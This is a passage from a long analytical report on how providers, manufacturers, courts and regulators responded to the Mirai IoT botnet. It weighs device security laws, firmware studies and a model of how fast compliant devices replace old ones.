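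Blocking telnet was a cruder fix, and network operators disagreed about whether providers would do it. In a discussion on their mailing list on 16 November, Beckman (2016) doubted that a provider would "expend much effort blocking customers". Within an hour, Knipe (2016) replied that his network had started to block port 23, the telnet port, to its customers' equipment. IBTimes UK quotes a supporter of such blocks, who noted that providers had restricted port 25 to deal with email abuse and customers had adapted. A manager at a network security company objected that many people still used telnet legitimately.

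Rudis, Beardsley and colleagues (2017) report in *National Exposure Index* that the number of devices responding on port 23, the telnet port, fell from 14.8 million in 2016 to just under 10 million in 2017. They attribute the fall to blocking by internet providers and to botnets that knocked devices offline, but they didn't measure either effect, and they changed their scanning methods between the two years. Mirai hides devices from such scans by closing telnet after it gets in, though even 600,000 hidden devices would account for only an eighth of the fall. It is also unclear how many of the devices were household ones, because Rapid7 (2020) found that at the providers with the most telnet services, the vast majority ran on the providers' own core equipment.

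Counts of infected devices give better evidence that providers acted. Between 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell 98.5% from roughly 39,000. It fell 90% at Vietnam's VNPT and 80% at Claro, a Latin American provider. These three networks account for 30% of the total decline. Thousands of owners acting separately are unlikely to have produced such large falls in a few networks, so the providers probably did something, although the study doesn't establish what. If they blocked telnet, the cameras kept their weak passwords and would be open to attack again if the block were lifted. Some networks were apparently still introducing such blocks nine years later. GreyNoise's *2026-01-14* (2026) describes what looks like a major backbone company starting to filter port 23, which telnet uses, that January.

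BrickerBot was vigilante malware that disabled weak devices so that criminals couldn't use them. SEC Consult reports that it destroyed large numbers of Xiongmai devices. This was one of the few responses that permanently removed old devices, since a destroyed camera can't rejoin a botnet. But the owner loses a working camera and may well replace it with another cheap one.

Xiongmai's recall did much less. Three days after the attack on Dyn, the company announced that it would recall millions of devices and threatened legal action over what it called false statements (Krebs on Security, 2016). The next day its marketing director put the number at fewer than 10,000 cameras (Toh, 2016). Two years later a Flashpoint analyst told Krebs on Security (2018) that the recall had never taken place. Even a sincere recall would have been difficult, because more than 100 companies sold the hardware under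 their own brands and most owners had never heard of Xiongmai. Owners couldn't fix the devices themselves either, because the telnet password was part of the firmware, which lacked the tools to disable it.

Xiongmai also claimed that it had switched telnet off by default in September 2015. If so, its main fix came a year before the attacks, and Mirai took over older devices that were still in people's homes and shops. SEC Consult says only that the company "eventually fixed" the flaws in new products.

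Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic had also begun to require unique passwords by 3 October 2016, less than two weeks after the attack on Krebs. Makers can hardly redesign their products that fast, so Mirai probably wasn't the reason. ACM DTRAP's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Mirai?* found 147 published security flaws that mention default passwords, going back to 1999, so makers had had plenty of warning. Dahua and Huawei did improve their default settings after the attacks, which counts somewhat against the view that makers change nothing until a law compels them, but both sell under their own names and have a reputation to lose. Dahua also told an industry analyst that it was preparing a trade-in programme for old devices, but wouldn't say how many were vulnerable.

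The arrests did not change any devices. British police detained Daniel Kaye, who had caused the Telekom outage and attacked Lonestar, at Luton airport in February 2017, and a German court later gave him an 18-month suspended sentence. The three young Americans who wrote Mirai each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, which included work for the FBI, according to *6 IoT Security Reminders Three Years After Mirai* (Buntz, 2019). One of them, Paras Jha, also had to pay $8.6 million to Rutgers University, which he had repeatedly attacked.

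The quickest fixes came from organisations that could act without involving the device owners. Google's Project Shield was protecting Krebs's site within four days, and Telekom was updating routers within two days. Safer new products took months or years, except where makers had begun work before the attacks, and the laws requiring them came later still. Vandalism was the only response that clearly removed many of the old cameras and recorders outside a provider's control.

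Mirai alone can't show how typical the response to it was, or what would have been fixed without it. Carna, an earlier botnet, is a rough comparison. In 2012 its operator used default passwords to take over 420,000 devices and scan the internet with them. Carna caused no famous outage, and four years later the same weakness was still common enough for Mirai to exploit. This suggests people respond more to harm than to demonstrations, but two botnets are weak evidence, and the different responses may be due as much to the years between them as to Mirai's outages. Mirai also used about the easiest method available and was very obvious, so the response to it is a poor guide to how people would treat a more complicated flaw or an intruder that is harder to notice.

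### After the code became public

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the attack on Krebs, Mirai's author posted its source code on a hacking forum. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, a sign that many operators were now competing for the same devices. Some operators attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers.

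The newcomers began by adding passwords, and the researchers collected 48 new sets of logins between November and February. They turned to software flaws almost as quickly. Mirai was using the router flaw less than three weeks after it was published in early November, and the botnet then roughly doubled in size. So even if the saturation argument held for default passwords, many devices were still open to a new method. SecurityWeek reported that about 41 million devices had port 7547 open, though an open port doesn't prove that a device has the flaw.

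Later versions of Mirai relied less on telnet. The network security company F5 lists five offshoots built from parts of Mirai (Annie, Persirai, Satori, Masuta and Pure Masuta), and only Persirai and Satori break in through telnet. F5 notes that the other methods take a few more steps and reach fewer devices, because each works only on particular makes or models. Removing default passwords would therefore still have made criminals' work harder. But F5 also counts at least 46 million home routers open to one attack on their remote management. A unique password doesn't stop that attack, so the owners need new firmware.

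Default passwords were also still in use. Security Affairs reported in 2018 that Mirai and Satori had recently infected huge numbers of Xiongmai devices. In September 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35451* (2025) recorded cameras with built-in administrator passwords that owners couldn't change. Many of these cameras also had telnet or a similar service that owners couldn't turn off.

Xiongmai's newer products had a different weakness. They connected automatically to a cloud service that let owners watch their cameras by phone but also let strangers reach the cameras through a home router. SEC Consult found that the service's device numbers were easy to guess and that the administrator password was blank by default. An attacker who got in could replace the firmware, so restarting the camera would no longer remove the malware. Xiongmai had seven months' notice before SEC Consult published these flaws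 in October 2018 and, according to SEC Consult, fixed none of them. From a small random sample, SEC Consult estimated that at least 9 million Xiongmai devices were online through the service, including devices behind firewalls that had kept Mirai out.

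## Device security laws and how long they take to change the devices in use

In October 2018, when SEC Consult published the flaws that Xiongmai had left unfixed, no security law for connected devices was in force in any American state. California's governor had approved the first such law, SB-327, on 28 September, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), but makers had until January 2020 to comply.

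Other governments followed, but nearly all their rules apply only to new products or to the government's own equipment. A household camera bought before the rules began can stay online unchanged. The table shows years since the attack on Brian Krebs's site on 21 September 2016.

| Rule | Start | Years after Mirai | Main requirement | How long updates must last | Devices already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
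| California SB-327 | 1 January 2020 | 3.3 | "Reasonable" security, such as a different password on each unit | No requirement | Unaffected |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | 19 June 2020 | 3.7 | Voluntary baseline for consumer products | Maker publishes a period | Unaffected |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act | 2020 | About 4 | Security standards for devices that federal agencies buy | No fixed length | Unaffected in homes |
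| UK product security rules | 29 April 2024 | 7.6 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated update period | Any length the maker publishes | Unaffected |
| EU radio-equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | 8.9 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments | No fixed length | Unaffected |
| US order on unsupported network equipment | 5 February 2026 | 9.4 | Federal agencies replace equipment that no longer gets updates | As long as an agency uses the device | Agencies remove them by August 2027 |
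| US restrictions on foreign-made routers | 23 March 2026 | 9.5 | No approval for new foreign-made models without an exemption | No requirement | Still legal, with updates allowed until at least 2029 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 (reporting), 11 December 2027 (the rest) | 10.0 and 11.2 | Security from design to maintenance | Normally at least five years | Makers report attacks but need not fix the flaws |

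### What makers have to do

SB-327 requires security features that suit a device's function and the information it holds. Under the text in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), makers of devices that people can log in to from outside the home network can comply by putting a different password on every unit or making the buyer choose a new login before first use. Either would have defeated Mirai's list of factory passwords, at least on the login that the owner knows about. A hidden second login, like the telnet one in Xiongmai's products, is a harder case. A court could still find such a device unreasonably insecure, because the password rule is subject to the general requirement for suitable security features. Oregon's similar law covers only devices for personal or household use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New California IoT Law Requires Security for Connected Devices*.

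According to the British government's guidance page, *Regulations*, makers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords. They must also publish a way to report security problems and state how long they will provide updates. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) define this support period as a minimum length of time with an end date, but they don't specify how long it must be. A maker can therefore meet this requirement by promising only six months of updates, although buyers can compare the periods that different makers promise.

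The British rules also place duties on importers and retailers. This partly answers the objection that anonymous manufacturers hide behind front companies, since a chain of shops can't close and reopen under another name so easily. The duties probably help less when someone orders a camera directly from a seller abroad. The rules exclude medical devices, smart meters, car chargers, most laptops and, since February 2025, most vehicles. Some of these products have their own security rules.

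Britain's three duties come from its own earlier code of practice and match key provisions of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices. The standard is voluntary, but it gives manufacturers that sell in many countries a single set of requirements to design for. This fits Schneier's expectation that rules in a few large markets will improve products everywhere.

The European Union has gone further. Its cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, Regulation 2022/30, cover wireless products that connect to the internet, and began to apply a year later than planned. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers wired products and software. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that makers must address security at every stage from planning to maintenance, and that some products will need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Makers must provide security updates for as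 long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. No other rule in the table sets a minimum period of security updates for household products.

Products that reached the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the Act's design and update duties unless the maker substantially modifies them. But since September 2026, the Act has required makers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, even if they sold it years ago. Officials should therefore learn more about attacks on old cameras, but they can't use the Act to make anyone repair them.

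The December 2027 date might still slip. The timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* had not changed as of August 2026, but makers are still waiting for the technical standards that will set out how to comply. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving drafters two more months to finish the standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The Commission expects further standards only on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin, leaving very little time to redesign products. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE says it wants the start dates to depend on when the standards are ready. A delay could also leave a gap in the rules, because the radio-equipment rules end on the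 day the Act fully applies, according to *EU*, a notice from the Chinese research institute CAICT.

American federal law requires much less of companies that sell to households. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* traces the 2020 Act to a Senate bill of August 2017 that never passed. Both covered only devices the government buys. The Act could still improve products for everyone if makers sell the same models to agencies and households, though agencies presumably buy few of the cheapest cameras.

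The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, planned a voluntary label for household devices called the Cyber Trust Mark. It set up the framework in March 2024 and conditionally approved 11 organisations to run the scheme, led by the testing company UL Solutions (FCC, 2026). But in June 2025 the FCC paused the programme over UL Solutions' ties to China, and the company stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). The FCC announced a replacement in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). Staff were then still reviewing the first recommendations on the scheme, more than two years after it began, and had not yet put them out for public comment. Even a working label would affect only makers that apply for it, and those with the worst products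 have the least reason to apply.

### Where the years went

Most of the delay came before the laws passed. California approved SB-327 2.0 years after the attack on Krebs, then gave makers 1.3 years to comply. Britain passed its Act in December 2022, 6.2 years after the attack. According to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, ministers signed the detailed regulations in September 2023, and the rules took effect 1.4 years after the Act passed. The Cyber Resilience Act became law 8.2 years after the attack, and its main duties apply 3.0 years after that. Passing the laws earlier could have saved five years or more, compared with a year or two at most from shorter transitions.

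How much these delays weaken the hardening claim depends on how fast AI improves. In April 2026, Anthropic described flaws that Claude Mythos had found, 20 months before the main European duties are due to begin. New European products won't all have to meet the Act's standards until well after AI became good at finding flaws, and older products will stay in use for years after that. This doesn't mean that AI can already exploit every old camera at scale.

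It is hard to tell how much Mirai influenced these laws. Senators introduced the 2017 bill ten months after the attack on Dyn, and Censys presents the bill as a response to Mirai and the attacks that copied it. The British government cited Mirai as an example of the danger when it announced that its rules had taken effect. California's law, by contrast, is titled "Information privacy: connected devices" and is meant to protect a device and the information in it rather than the victims of traffic floods, although a unique password on the device helps those victims too.

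Recent American measures respond mainly to threats from foreign governments. The national security assessment behind the router restrictions lists botnets among the dangers of a hacked router, but the attacks it names are the Chinese campaigns Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon. This partly supports the hardening claim, because officials acted even though Volt Typhoon caused no outages. A quiet incident can therefore prompt a response if security agencies find it. However, worries about China shaped this response as much as the flaws in the routers did.

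### Equipment already in use

The strongest rule on old equipment applies only to the US government. In February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, issued an order on "edge devices" that no longer get updates. Edge devices include routers, firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from home, according to a joint fact sheet on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Foreign governments' hackers use these devices to enter networks and stay there.

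Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies had three months to list the devices CISA had identified as unsupported. They have one year to replace those already past their support dates and 18 months to remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified. After two years they must have a process that continuously finds devices nearing the end of support. As of December 2026 only the deadline for the lists has passed, and the main removals are due in February and August 2027. A commentary from SANS, a security training organisation, calls the timetable generous and suggests that agencies move faster.

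The order also covers equipment that contractors manage for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. But CISA can't give a similar order to households or ordinary companies. Like Deutsche Telekom in 2016, the federal government can act quickly because it controls the devices and would suffer if they failed. To do the same for home cameras, a government would have to force owners to discard working products or pay for the replacements itself.

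CISA issued another order on 10 June 2026, on which security updates agencies should install first. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency cited AI's effect on the number of flaws being found and the shrinking time available to fix them. The order is closer to deliberate hardening than to a reaction to one incident. It may help agencies patch equipment that still gets updates, but not devices past end of life.

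The restrictions on foreign-made routers show how a security rule can miss old devices and even make them harder to repair. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) stopped approving new models of consumer router designed, developed or assembled abroad unless the defence or homeland security department exempts them. Because the rule depends on where a router is made, a Taiwanese router with excellent firmware needs an exemption, while a badly secured one designed and built entirely in Ohio doesn't. Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up* (2026) confirms that the restrictions neither ban nor recall routers already in homes.

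Existing rules would also have stopped makers from updating those routers. Since December 2025, the FCC has barred companies from modifying approved equipment once it is on the agency's list of security risks, and a firmware update counts as a modification. The FCC waived this ban on the day it listed the routers, at first until March 2027. In May 2026, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and expanded it to cover more kinds of update. Staff plan to recommend that the commission consider a permanent rule. Without one, or another extension, makers could lose permission to patch these routers while many are still in use.

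Exemptions have since softened the restrictions. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* that ASUS can introduce new models until 6 March 2028, following a similar approval for Netgear. Zyxel and EnGenius have also received conditional exemptions for consumer routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

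TP-Link, possibly the largest supplier of routers to American homes, still had no exemption in November 2026. Its older models are still on sale, but its newest ones are not, according to Slashdot's *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. If newer models are generally more secure, this could slow the spread of more secure routers in American homes, at least among people who keep buying TP-Link.

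### Who checks

There is little evidence that makers obey these laws. Britain's regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is. The government's guidance gives no figures for inspections or penalties. Buyers can't sue under California's SB-327, which leaves enforcement to public lawyers such as the state's attorney general, and the law specifies no penalties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*. A small foreign maker might reasonably expect not to face enforcement.

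In September 2025, GCVE recorded cameras with fixed administrator passwords. This is a warning sign, but the cameras may be older than the laws or sold only where the laws don't apply. A better test would be to buy a random sample of new products each year and check them against the rules. Studying firmware alone could reveal fixed passwords, but not whether a shop had told buyers when updates would end.

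Censys says American coverage is inconsistent and leaves makers a lot of discretion. A device can also comply with the law and still be insecure. A router with a serious flaw in its web page might meet every British requirement if it has a unique password and its maker publishes a contact address and an end date for updates.

### How fast new products replace old ones

When the British rules began, 99% of UK adults already owned at least one smart device, according to Cyber Exchange's *PSTI product security regime comes into force*. A simple model shows how quickly a law on new sales could change the devices in use.

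Suppose no device in use complies when the law begins. Devices last *L* years on average, and owners retire a constant fraction, 1/*L*, of them each year. The total number in use grows at rate *g*, so new sales must cover retirements and growth. A share *c* of the devices sold complies.

Let *N* be the number of all devices in use and *U* the number that don't comply, both relative to the total at the start. Then *N* = e^(gt) after *t* years, and *U* changes as follows:

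dU/dt = −U/L + (1 − c)(1/L + g)N

Retirements reduce *U* by U/L a year. New sales are (1/L + g)N a year, of which a fraction 1 − c doesn't comply. Starting from *U* = 1, the solution is:

U(t) = (1 − c)e^(gt) + c·e^(−t/L)

Dividing by *N* gives the non-compliant share of all devices:

share(t) = (1 − c) + c·e^(−(1/L + g)t)

Suppose devices last 7 years on average, the market grows 10% a year and 80% of new devices sold comply with the law. After five years, the non-compliant share of devices in use has fallen from 100% to about 44%, but the number of non-compliant devices has fallen only to 0.72 of its starting level. That number reaches a minimum of about 0.70 soon after year 7 and then rises, because the market keeps growing and a fifth of new sales don't comply. By year 15 the share is down to 22% but the number is back to 0.99 of its starting level, so an attacker has almost as many weak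 devices to choose from as when the law began.

In year 5, devices from before the law still make up 68% of the weak devices. By year 15 they make up only about 12%, and the rest are non-compliant products that people bought after the law.

All three inputs are guesses. There are few good measurements of how long households keep cameras and routers, and a router that an internet provider replaces may last much less time than a wall-mounted camera. The next table changes each input separately.

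| Inputs | Share after 5 years | Number after 5 years | Number after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case (*L* = 7, *g* = 0.1, *c* = 0.8) | 44% | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Mean life of 3.5 years | 32% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Mean life of 14 years | 54% | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 95% of new sales comply | 33% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 50% of new sales comply | 65% | 1.07 | 2.30 |
| No growth | 59% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Growth of 20% a year | 34% | 0.94 | 4.11 |

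Over five years, device lifetimes matter about as much as compliance. Over 15 years they hardly matter, so uncertainty about them has little effect on the long-run result. Growth then has the largest effect, with faster growth lowering the non-compliant share but raising the number of non-compliant devices. Of the inputs that a device law can realistically change, compliance matters most in the long run. Raising it from 80% to 95% cuts the number of non-compliant devices in year 15 by about two thirds, while halving the life of every device cuts it by less than a tenth.

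Non-compliant devices can also build up in the years before a law takes effect. If the market grew by 10% a year between Mirai and the British rules, and no new products complied, the number of non-compliant devices more than doubled by the time the rules began. The later fall to 0.70 of that level would still leave about 1.5 times as many as in 2016. Some makers had already dropped shared passwords, so this estimate is too high. But even if half of the products sold in those years would have met the rules, the number never falls below about 1.1 times its 2016 level. This result depends heavily on growth. In a market that isn't growing, the number falls below its 2016 level as soon as the law takes effect, if not before.

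In the model, a compliant device stays compliant forever, but in practice makers eventually stop updating it. With a mean device life of 7 years and 10% growth, about 30% of devices in use would no longer receive updates if every maker provided them for only five years. With seven years of updates, the figure would be 18%. Owners could legally keep all those devices online.

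## Firmware studies: whether newly made devices became safer

In the long run, the number of weak devices depends heavily on how safe new ones are. Regulators have published little about that, but many makers post firmware on their support pages, where researchers can download and analyze it. Their studies suggest that passwords and updates have improved, while the underlying code has changed much less.

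### How researchers examine firmware

A maker usually distributes firmware as an image, a single file that holds the operating system and all the programs on the device. *AUTOFIRM* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that downloads large numbers of images from makers' websites, unpacks each one into folders, and searches the folders for 349 pieces of reused software. Most of these are open-source libraries, ready-made code for common jobs such as encrypting a connection. A library file usually contains its version number as readable text. The tool extracts this number and looks up the version in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws.

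This method raises many false alarms. *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026) points out that a maker may fix a flaw in an old copy of OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, without changing the version number. The device may also never run the flawed code. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that 92.0% of a sample of alerts from similar scanners were false, often because the software never called the flawed function. Those alerts concerned open-source projects, and the rate for device firmware could be quite different.

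The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in most of these devices, causes a similar problem because makers leave out the parts they don't need. *Towards Reliable and Scalable Linux Kernel CVE Attribution* (2022) found that matching by version alone flagged flaws in parts that the firmware didn't contain. Vom Dorp and Helmke (2022) excluded such flaws from the results for 61 kernels in *Home Router Security Report 2022*, a study of routers on sale in Europe, which lowered the median number of serious flaws per kernel from 149 to 58. One router maker told them that at least 84% of the matches for its products were false. An attacker may need only one real flaw, and about nine of the 58 could be real even if that percentage applied to every maker.

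Matching also misses flaws, because it finds only published ones in software that the tool recognises. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) lists Xiongmai among the makers with very few known flaws per image, but checking for outdated libraries doesn't reveal the blank administrator passwords that SEC Consult found in Xiongmai's products. Cameras may also score well because they contain less reused software. In the collection that Chen and colleagues studied, 80% of camera images had eight or fewer of the libraries, while 80% of router images had 36 or fewer.

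Researchers usually can't analyze encrypted firmware. Vom Dorp and Helmke had to leave out Huawei, one of the most common makers of devices in the Mirai botnet, because its firmware images were encrypted or unavailable.

### How long flaws last

Chen and colleagues collected 6,901 firmware images from 21 makers, mostly of network equipment. Of the 18,285 library versions they identified, 11,342 had known flaws. In 67.3% of cases, the maker had not replaced an outdated library in later firmware. The number of distinct flaws rose to a peak of 399 in 2017. They take this as a sign that security isn't improving, but the evidence is weak because the count also rises when researchers look harder and publish more flaws.

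They also report that flawed library versions persisted for up to about 4,500 days, or 12 years, measured from the firmware's release to the flaw's discovery. The maker could hardly have fixed the flaw during that time, because it was not yet known. The figure shows that people keep discovering flaws in old, unchanged firmware long after its release. An attacker able to find those flaws before anyone published them could have used them all along.

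The paper's figures for how quickly makers updated libraries are inconsistent. It gives an average of 1.34 years, but also reports that 80% of libraries took more than two years, which would put the average above 1.6 years.

*Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (Oser, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer measure for Axis, a Swedish maker of network cameras. It used the company's release notes and software licence statements for 793 device models to work out how long Axis took to patch each flaw after it became public. The average was 953 days. A quarter of the patches came within 316 days and half within 634, but the slowest quarter took more than 1,170 days and the slowest patch took 6,017, or about 16.5 years.

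These intervals cover only the flaws that Axis eventually patched. The study found no patches for 423 of the models. But some of the flaws may have been harmless in a camera, which would have given Axis little reason to hurry. Because Axis documents its patches so well, it is probably better than most companies at issuing them, yet half of its patches took about 21 months or longer.

### Routers in 2020 and 2022

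The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE did two similar studies of home routers, two years apart, each time downloading the latest firmware that makers offered. The 2020 figures on updates come from the institute's *Significant security flaws detected in Home Routers*, and the rest come from vom Dorp and Helmke.

| | March 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers in the sample | 127 | 122 |
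| No update in the past year | 46 (36%) | 27 (22%) |
| Longest time since an update | More than 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Kernels from version 4.4, which has unusually long support | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Makers were issuing updates more often. Some of the worst cases may have disappeared from the data only because makers took abandoned products off their websites, but the median age of the firmware also fell, and losing a few outliers wouldn't change the median much. One router that cost less than €30 had received an update six days before the researchers collected the data, so a low price doesn't rule out prompt updates.

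Logins built into the firmware also became much rarer. In 2022 the researchers found them in 21 devices, 12 of which had passwords they could easily crack, such as "admin" or "root". The number of weak passwords hadn't fallen, but a stored password is dangerous only if some service on the device accepts it. Vom Dorp and Helmke suggest that makers may have been responding to a European specification whose first requirement is to avoid universal default passwords. If so, new products improved in response to published rules, as the externality argument predicts, although the rules were voluntary.

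The operating systems were worse. Of 121 kernels in the 2022 sample, 93 no longer received official updates, and 27 were 2.6-series versions released in 2009 or 2010. A maker can therefore update its firmware every few months and still ship a kernel more than ten years old.

The 2022 sample left out routers supplied by internet providers. One router maker complained that this excluded more than half of the German market. Provider-supplied routers may well be in better condition, since providers can often update them remotely. The study was also done before the British and EU rules took effect, so it can't show what they have changed.

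### Protections that makers leave out

Manufacturers can make flaws harder to exploit without knowing where they are. A common flaw is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the code the program will run next. An attacker who controls that address can take over the program. One defence is a stack canary, a secret value stored beside the address. The program checks this value before using the address and stops if the value has changed.

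Compilers, the tools that turn source code into working programs, have been able to add canaries automatically since 2005. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly three million program files from device firmware and found canaries in 29.7% of them, compared with 85.3% in Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers. Many of the protected files came from two makers of network storage, QNAP and Synology, and the share drops to 3.28% when their files are excluded.

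The German router maker AVM had canaries in 81.5% of its files, while 11 other makers had none. Some chips limit another protection, but the gap between makers suggests that most could protect their devices better with the hardware they already use. Yu and colleagues found no clear increase in the use of these protections over time, though newer kernels were gradually replacing older ones.

CITL, an independent software testing lab, presented an earlier study in its talk *Ground Truth* (2019). It covered more than 6,000 firmware images and reported that makers removed protections more often than they added them over a product's life. Many protections became more common between 2012 and 2018, but an important one, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, became rarer. CITL's lead engineer suggested in Decipher's *data shows iot security is moving backward* that developers may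 add a useful new library, find that it won't work with a protection switched on, and switch the protection off. The loss then goes unnoticed unless someone tests for the protection.

Some developers don't know that they can switch on canaries. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) found that only two of 47 teams in competitions to build secure devices had done so. The paper also cites a rate of canary use below 0.2% in firmware for microcontrollers, the small chips that run simpler devices. These chips differ too much from those in routers for a direct comparison.

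### How old code gets into new products

A company that sells a camera under its own name may have written very little of the camera's software. The maker of the main chip supplies a software development kit, which contains drivers, libraries and tools that already work on that chip. The camera company adds its own features and brand, and often leaves the rest unchanged. If the chip maker stops maintaining the kit, or the camera company never moves to a newer version, a camera designed this year can contain libraries from many years ago.

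One router maker told vom Dorp and Helmke that its choice of kernel depended on these kits. They replied that this only moves the problem to the suppliers. The kits can't be the whole explanation, because another maker in the same study used supported kernels in 17 of 23 cases.

Companies also share compiled program files. Yu and colleagues found the same files in different products and even different brands, and a company can't add canaries to such a file unless someone rebuilds it from the source code. Firmware may also lack newer protections because the tools used to build it are too old to offer them. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) reports that the maker of a Holy Stone drone built its firmware with a 2018 version of a common tool, and that most of the programs lacked canaries and two other basic protections.

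The web server Boa, a program that sends a device's settings page to the owner's browser, has survived in this way long after its development ended in 2005. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 internet hosts that still reported running it. Over 82,000 of them were exposing Wi-Fi cameras. About 19,900 hosts also presented a certificate from the chip maker Realtek, which fits Microsoft's 2022 finding that Boa often enters products through chip makers' kits.

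The certificates tie only about 4% of the hosts to Realtek, though others may use the same kit without the certificate. The count also doesn't show how many of the devices are new. Censys has seen a gradual move away from Boa in the last few years, so some makers have probably replaced it. But if someone finds a new flaw in Boa, no central project remains to fix it. Each company has to write or obtain its own fix, and some may not know that their products contain Boa.

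Reusing code isn't a problem in itself. *One Bad Apple* found very few known flaws in images from OpenWrt, a router operating system that volunteers maintain. All About Industries (2025) reports on a study of industrial routers which found that many makers used modified versions of OpenWrt with known flaws. Some makers' own patches had introduced new problems. The two studies used different samples, but the contrast suggests that keeping the copy up to date matters most.

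Owners can't fix this by replacing Boa with a newer web server. The maker combines the kernel, the libraries, the web server and its own code into one image, computes a short fingerprint of the whole file, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before installing an image, the device checks the signature and recomputes the fingerprint. Changing even one byte changes the fingerprint, so the device rejects an altered image. Many devices also store their programs in a compressed, read-only format called Squashfs, so even an owner who can log in can't simply overwrite one file. Chen and colleagues found Squashfs in 2,712 images.

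Signing stops intruders from installing their own firmware, as they could on Xiongmai's cameras. But it also means that only the maker can repair a device that accepts only signed firmware. *Match & Mend* (2025) describes a research tool that patches known flaws directly in compiled programs. Someone still has to work out which function is affected, and in one case the researchers had to adapt the official fix to the older code by hand. A device that checks signatures would also not run the patched program unless the maker signed it.

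### Passwords and updates in recent products

*Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of improvement. It examined six devices from Amazon's January 2025 bestseller lists and found no factory password shared between units. A printer had a different PIN on each unit, and a TP-Link camera had its local login switched off until the owner created one. The paper also cites a survey of 170 consumer devices with available manuals, of which only 4.7% had a documented default password.

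All six devices had a way to update the firmware, and three either started an update themselves or were described as updating automatically. Automatic updates matter because owners are bad at updating by hand. When 28 volunteers tried to check for updates, they found the state of the device's firmware in only 38 of 84 attempts. In another 19, they reached an update for the phone app and wrongly believed they had followed the advice.

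Six bestsellers are weak evidence about the cheapest cameras from unknown brands. The researchers relied on apps, settings pages and documentation, so they could have missed a hidden login like the one in Xiongmai's products. Still, the result agrees with the decline in built-in logins that vom Dorp and Helmke saw, and two methods this different are unlikely to share the same error.

The signs of stagnation come from less selective samples. Yu and colleagues included images from as far back as 1998, and large collections give extra weight to makers that leave a lot of old firmware online. Old firmware can't explain all of the stagnation, though, because the 2022 router study excluded end-of-life products and still found unsupported kernels in most of its sample. For products made since then, there is much better evidence about passwords than about the firmware code.

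The hardening claim depends on which weaknesses makers have fixed. Shared passwords, which Mirai used to break into devices, have become rarer. Flaws in old libraries take more skill to exploit, but AI could provide that skill. Chen and colleagues found that buffer overflows were the most common type of flaw in reused libraries, yet most makers had not adopted the protection designed to stop them. The evidence therefore supports the repair link better than the relevance link. Automatic updates could help with both, because they let a maker replace an old library on devices it has already sold, but only while the maker still supports the product.

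## Internet scans: where exposure fell quickly and where it persisted

Researchers find out how many weak devices are in use by contacting devices over the internet and counting the responses. Repeated counts are the most direct test of the reach link because they can show how many weak devices disappear after an incident and how quickly. The number of devices with one widespread weakness fell by more than 90% in two months, while the numbers for other weaknesses barely fell in a year.

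### How a scan works and what it misses

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one computer to try them all. A scanner sends a short connection request to a chosen port on each address. If a device answers, the scanner can read its banner or send a second message that only a device with a particular flaw would answer.

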